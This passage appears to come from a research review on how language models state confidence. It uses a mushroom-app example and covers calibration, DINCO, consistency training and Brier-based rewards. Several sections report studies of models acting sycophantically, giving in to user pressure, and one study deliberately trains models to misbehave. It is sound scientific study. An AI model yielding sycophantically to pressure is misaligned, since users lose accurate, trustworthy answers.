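| Illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Uneven mix of lines | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |

All three changed people's decisions, but only the illusion clearly changed the length they reproduced. The reproduced length shows how long a line looked, which isn't quite the same as a credence. Someone who knows that most lines are long should think it more likely that a given line is long, even if it looks no longer.

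A developer could give a model the same text and end it with a request for either a probability or a decision. If a child's presence changes the decision but not the probability, the model has probably changed only its threshold for acting. If both change, the model's credence may have changed, or it may have reported a different probability without changing its credence.

Reversing the question can expose another bias. Suppose a model gives 80% to "edible" and 40% to "inedible". If it adds the same number of points to whichever outcome the question names, it adds 10, and the corrected figure for "edible" is 70%. Dong and colleagues used a similar correction on 16 models, most of which had seemed reluctant to act when "yes" meant acting. In four, a preference for the word "no" explained most of the reluctance. The other 12 were still reluctant after the correction.

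Even with such checks, several explanations may fit the same answers. Kim (2026), in *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models*, imagines someone who has the same evidence about a test item under two payoff schemes but calls it "old" 80% of the time under one and 20% under the other. The payoff could be part of a richer internal state, act directly on the response, or set a separate criterion, and the answers alone don't show which.

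### What do internal measurements add?

Researchers can look inside an open model for information that its answers don't reveal. Laubrock trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including negated ones. The probes were right almost every time in every model, although several base models answered badly. Those models had the information, but their answers didn't reflect it until post-training improved them. If a new wording made a model's answers about mushrooms less accurate but left a probe just as accurate, the developer would have reason to think the model could still tell the mushrooms apart.

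In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) study a signal closer to the decision. When a model chooses between answers A and B, they subtract B's raw score from A's. A positive difference means the model favours A, and a larger difference in either direction means a stronger preference. They ask whether this difference behaves like the noisy evidence in signal detection theory or merely happens to predict accuracy.

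The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B, which answered immediately, and Gemini Flash 3, which reasoned first. Most of the tasks were simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had higher contrast. They made many images of equal difficulty by varying irrelevant details. If the gap reflects evidence, a model should be right more often when the gap is larger, even among equally difficult images. As images get easier, the gap should also grow for right answers and shrink for wrong ones, because a model will misjudge an easy image only if its evidence slightly favors the wrong answer.

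The first pattern appeared in every simple visual task the researchers analysed, and the second appeared in all but one case, where Gemma 3's gap on wrong answers stayed flat. Both also appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 judged which of two cities had more people, although Qwen was right only 62% of the time. This is good evidence that, in simple choices, the gap tracks something like the strength of the evidence.

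The gap also predicted when Qwen would withhold an answer. After Qwen judged the contrast of two patches, the researchers told it to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It kept 12% of its answers, and 99.95% of those were correct. Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal because Qwen mostly withheld the answers with the smallest gaps. But 91% of the withheld answers were also correct, so although Qwen ranked its answers well, it applied a much stricter threshold than 60%.

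The gap alone can't separate evidence from criterion. Its sign determines the answer, so it already includes any bias towards one response. When two circles were the same size, for example, Qwen would have called the lower one larger only about 12.5% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the gap represents a probability of being right or only raw evidence, which would need adjusting for its reliability. In more complex questions about blurred scenes, the gap still predicted accuracy, but it no longer shrank on wrong answers as the images got clearer. The gap may also differ from the confidence a model states in words.

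In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied where that stated number comes from in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones just before it gave its rating. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, and they selected the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's confidence. By comparing internal activity before and after the replacement, they traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers.

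Removing the most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers in these cases. The researchers also weakened the signal from the top ten components while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. On one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to 11 for Qwen and from 57 to 2 for Llama. On a multiple-choice set, the gap fell less, from 28 points to 19 for Qwen and from 17 to 7 for Llama. The researchers found similar components in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

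These components don't seem to check whether an answer is true. In one example, Qwen's answer described Henry Feilden, a politician, as an architect. Across the selected cases, replacing the model's answer with the truth, a plausible wrong answer or something absurd, such as "board game", lowered its preference for high numbers by similar amounts. This evidence is limited because Zhao and colleagues had chosen cases in which the truth lowered confidence. In cases where the truth raised it, none of the top ten components were the same.

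When the researchers reworded the confidence question, 6 to 8 of the top ten components stayed the same. The effect of replacing the answer still varied about threefold between wordings, so a rewording can have an effect even when it involves mostly the same components. If a new wording lowered stated confidence through these components while accuracy and the gap between answer scores stayed the same, it would be reasonable to suspect a change in how the model reports confidence rather than in its evidence for the answer. The experiments didn't test whether stakes or an audience affect stated confidence through the same components.

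### What is a natural remark worth?

A developer can know how a remark lowers a model's confidence without knowing how far it should. The developer can choose a wording by coin flip so that it carries no information, or state exactly how common a sac is. But a walker may write, "Something about this one bothers me", and nobody knows how much more often people say this about inedible mushrooms than about edible ones.

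If the remark lowers the model's confidence from 80% to 70%, the drop is right only if the remark is about 1.7 times as common with inedible mushrooms as with edible ones. The same drop is an overreaction if the remark is only 1.2 times as common, because confidence should then be 77%, and an underreaction if it is three times as common, because confidence should then be 57%.

Collecting data may still leave the right answer uncertain. Suppose the developer checks 2,000 mushrooms, half of them edible, and finds the remark with 30 inedible ones and 20 edible ones. The estimated ratio is 1.5, which supports 73%. But with so few remarks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.9 to 2.6, so the right answer could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 82%. The ratio should also reflect only what the remark adds to the photograph, and it may differ for users of another app. Asking the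 model for its own estimate, as BASIL does, tests whether its numbers are consistent with each other but not whether the estimate is right.

A test can still catch extreme reactions. A fall from 80% to 5% would be warranted only if the remark were 76 times as common with inedible mushrooms as with edible ones, which is hard to believe of a vague worry. The test may not be able to determine whether a fall to 70% is warranted.

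## Can models be trained to ignore only what they should?

Suppose new wording lowers a model's confidence in its identification of a mushroom from 80% to 70%. A developer can try to train this shift away, but the easiest way to eliminate it is for the model to output 70% for every mushroom, whatever the evidence.

### An objective with two parts

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss smaller. Suppose the model sees a prompt with and without some added context and states confidences q₁ and q₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the claim is true, given everything in each prompt. A loss that covers both accuracy and invariance is

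½(q₁ − p₁)² + ½(q₂ − p₂)² + λ(q₁ − q₂)².

The developer doesn't know p₁ and p₂, but can replace the first two terms with Brier scores, because their average differs from those terms only by a constant. The last term penalises any difference between the two reports, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Training on the invariance penalty alone could produce a model whose stated confidence is always 70%, since the penalty for such a model is zero. The penalty can be computed without finding out whether the mushroom is edible. Calibration does require an outside source of truth, as *Position* (2026) notes in arguing for self-consistency as a training goal.

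Training on the Brier score alone should in principle produce invariance too, since equivalent prompts have the same p. But the effect is weak because small gaps hardly change the score. Adding the invariance penalty multiplies the loss from any gap between equivalent prompts by 1 + 4λ.

The two parts conflict when the added context is evidence. Suppose the right confidence is 80% from the photograph alone and 60% after the walker says, "I think it's poisonous." The loss is then smallest when the two reported confidences differ by 20/(1 + 4λ) percentage points.

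| λ | Photograph alone | After the walker's remark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 65% |
| 1 | 72% | 68% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 69.8% |

Increasing λ shrinks warranted shifts as well as unwarranted ones, and a large enough λ again produces a model that always says 70%. Replacing the penalty with λ(q₁ − q₂ − Δ)², where Δ is the warranted shift, would remove this conflict. Δ is 0 for a coin-flip rewording and 47 points for the sac, but nobody knows its value for most things a walker might say.

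### Asking about rival claims

A developer can also correct some incoherent confidence without retraining the model. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) start from a weakness they call suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept a claim because someone has presented it. Their slides include the example of a model that is 90% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confident that he was born in 1990.

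They predicted that models would do this more when they had less knowledge. To test it, they had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then asked it about each candidate separately and added up its confidence, counting duplicates only once. If its confidence reflected its knowledge, the total would be near 1 on questions it got right and near 0 on questions it got wrong. The total was near 0 for many of the questions it got wrong but very high for others, and both the mean and the median were higher for questions it got wrong than for those it got right. This supports the prediction, but correctness is only a rough sign of knowledge because a right answer can be a lucky guess.

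Their method, DINCO, divides the model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in that answer and its rivals, or by 1 if that total is less than 1. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a mushroom is a chanterelle. It then generates rival answers and, when asked about each separately, gives 60% to "false chanterelle", 30% to "jack-o'-lantern" and 90% to "girolle". A second, small model checks which answers contradict each other and gives "girolle" no weight, because it is another name for the chanterelle. The total is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8, so the corrected confidence is 0.9/1.8, or 50%. DINCO then averages this with the agreement among repeated answers. If four out of five answers are "chanterelle", the agreement is 80% and the final figure is 65%.

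The table compares DINCO with the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is right. Ranking is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one.

| Model and questions | Calibration error before | With DINCO | Ranking before | With DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 24 points | 10 points | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1, harder facts | 55 points | 9 points | 0.64 | 0.79 |
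| Gemini 2.5 Flash, harder facts | 41 points | 9 points | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The gains depend partly on access to token probabilities. DINCO had a ranking score of 0.61 when it used only GPT-4.1's written replies, well below the 0.75 from counting repeated answers. It also can't correct a firm misconception, because if a model is 95% sure of the wrong species and rejects every alternative, its confidence stays at 95%.

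The division might reduce the effect of irrelevant context. If a child's presence lowered all the model's ratings by a tenth, the total would also fall by a tenth, and the corrected figure would stay at 50%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't test this, and a context that lowered only the rating for "chanterelle" would still change the corrected figure.

Asking for all the probabilities in one reply is simpler. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports that this gave better calibration than asking for a single number. Wang and Stengel-Eskin object that a model can then make its figures add up by arithmetic, which hides the incoherence their method relies on.

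### Consistency training

Consistency training applies the invariance penalty to whole answers. The developer records a model's answer to a clean prompt, adds a cue such as "I like answer A" to the prompt, and trains the model to give its original answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this with a version that matches the model's internal activity on the two prompts. With either method, Gemma 3 27B avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user on about 80% of questions, up from 68%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 86% to 89% with matched answers and to 87% with matched activity. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than three points.

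The method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven kinds of consistency training, including both of these, on models they had trained to misbehave. Every kind made sycophancy worse more often than better, and reduced it in only 12 to 42% of runs.

Matching whole answers can also hide a cue's influence. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that models trained this way mentioned the cue less often even when it had changed their answer. Their alternative matches only how often the model picks the suggested option. If the model picks it in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without, training rewards samples that bring the 40% closer to 5% and doesn't constrain the explanation. This reduced sycophancy on unfamiliar kinds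 of cue at least as well as matching whole answers did, and the models mostly kept mentioning the cue. That would help the walker, who can discount a number if the model's explanation mentions that his own opinion lowered it.

Training a model to ignore framing is harder, because two framed descriptions often differ in content. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that framing reversed 28.6% of language models' decisions and that instructions in the prompt didn't help. They reduced the reversals by steering the models' internal activity rather than by training. But one of their frames changes "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", which adds a consequence. Another presents one option's effects as immediate and the other's as distant. A model that ignored such differences would sometimes ignore relevant information.

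### Do trained models still accept good corrections?

Irpan and colleagues warned that their models might learn to ignore too much. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this with four training methods and two small models. They took questions that a model got wrong on its own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and right suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

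Gupta and colleagues treat this as a failure because a good method would keep the benefit of correct suggestions. But the suggestions came without evidence, and in training they were right only 20% of the time, no better than guessing among four or five options. Ignoring such a user is close to what Bayes' rule requires. The problem is the training, which gave the models no reason to treat a better-informed user differently.

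The training's effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. One method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's tendency to follow wrong suggestions by 82% when they came before the answer options, as they had in training, but by only 17% when they came after.

Losing the ability to learn from evidence is more serious, and Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured it directly. After a model answered, they either pushed back ("I think the answer is X. Are you sure?") or supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. They then trained models on pairs of better and worse replies, either to resist pressure only or to resist pressure and accept evidence. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

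| Questions | Resist only: gave in to pressure | Resist only: corrected by evidence | Both goals: gave in to pressure | Both goals: corrected by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, training the model to resist pressure greatly reduced its ability to use evidence, and training it to do both restored that ability. But on maths, the model trained to do both gave in to pressure more often than before. Across four models and four sets of questions, this combined training improved both abilities in only 9 of 16 combinations.

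Other results favour training on both kinds of case. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training models only to resist made them reject good persuasion, while a balanced mix gave the best overall accuracy. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), three models trained only against sycophancy accepted 27 to 47% of correct suggestions. The same models accepted 65 to 80% when trained with a method that rewarded good reasoning paths.

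The trade-off may be worse when models can't reason before answering. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that giving in and correcting oneself behave like a single tendency when a model can't finish its reasoning, but like two separate ones when it can. Gupta and colleagues asked models to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so their results may overstate the problem for models that reason first. All these studies measured answers, which might not have changed even if a model's confidence had become too rigid or remained too easily swayed.

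### Rewarding honest confidence

The accuracy part of the loss can also train stated confidence directly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty:

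reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 100% earns 1, a wrong one at 100% loses 1, and a wrong one at 50% loses only 0.25.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could identify the mushroom as a bicycle, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. With both terms, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average if the model states p as its confidence. If a model gives 45% to species A and 35% to species B, its expected score is therefore 0.20 for naming A, 0.12 for B and 0 for the bicycle.

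With a logarithmic penalty, naming species A would earn −0.24 on average, and answering "bicycle" would score higher. SuffiCE can use such a penalty because it trains the model's confidence in answers that come from a separate, unchanged copy of the model.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, often with one or both paragraphs missing. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

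| Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 53 points | 53% | 40 points |
| Right answers only | 63% | 37 points | 54% | 46 points |
| With the Brier penalty | 62% | 3 points | 56% | 21 points |

The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. When the model trained on right answers was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34. According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training made a model uncertain when it was wrong, where before it had been confident. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

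### Do the gains hold when the context changes?

The reward doesn't depend on what the user wants or stands to lose, so a model earns no extra reward by adjusting its stated confidence for a worried parent. But a model can learn this only from the prompts used in training, and Damani and colleagues' main experiments varied the questions but not the stakes, wording or audience. Since calibration error rose from 3 points to 21 on unfamiliar questions, the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar conversations. On some unfamiliar questions, the trained model also still gave competing answers a total confidence above 100%, though by less than before.

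The evidence about the order of information is better. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that moved one strong piece of evidence to different positions in otherwise identical material. A second test paired a finding with its opposite and checked whether their joint effect matched the effect expected from each alone. One well-calibrated classifier did badly on both tests, so good calibration doesn't guarantee consistency. Reinforcement learning improved calibration and the results on both tests. Before training, Qwen3 without reasoning missed the expected joint effect by 7.5 decibels, a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. An error that large could turn a justified confidence of 80% into 41% or 96%.

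A developer could extend this kind of training to the mushroom app by choosing at random whether a prompt mentions a child, mentions a botanist or uses new wording. A model would then get its best average Brier score by ignoring these details. Other prompts could include real evidence, such as a sac or an opinion from someone with a stated record of accuracy. The same score would reward the model for changing its confidence by the right amount, without any invariance penalty.

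But training a model only on wordings chosen by coin flip risks teaching it that wording never matters, even when a walker has a reason for his choice of words. As in testing, telling the model about the coin would help. For some changes, the developer can avoid training by having the app restate probabilities in a standard form and apply the decision threshold itself.
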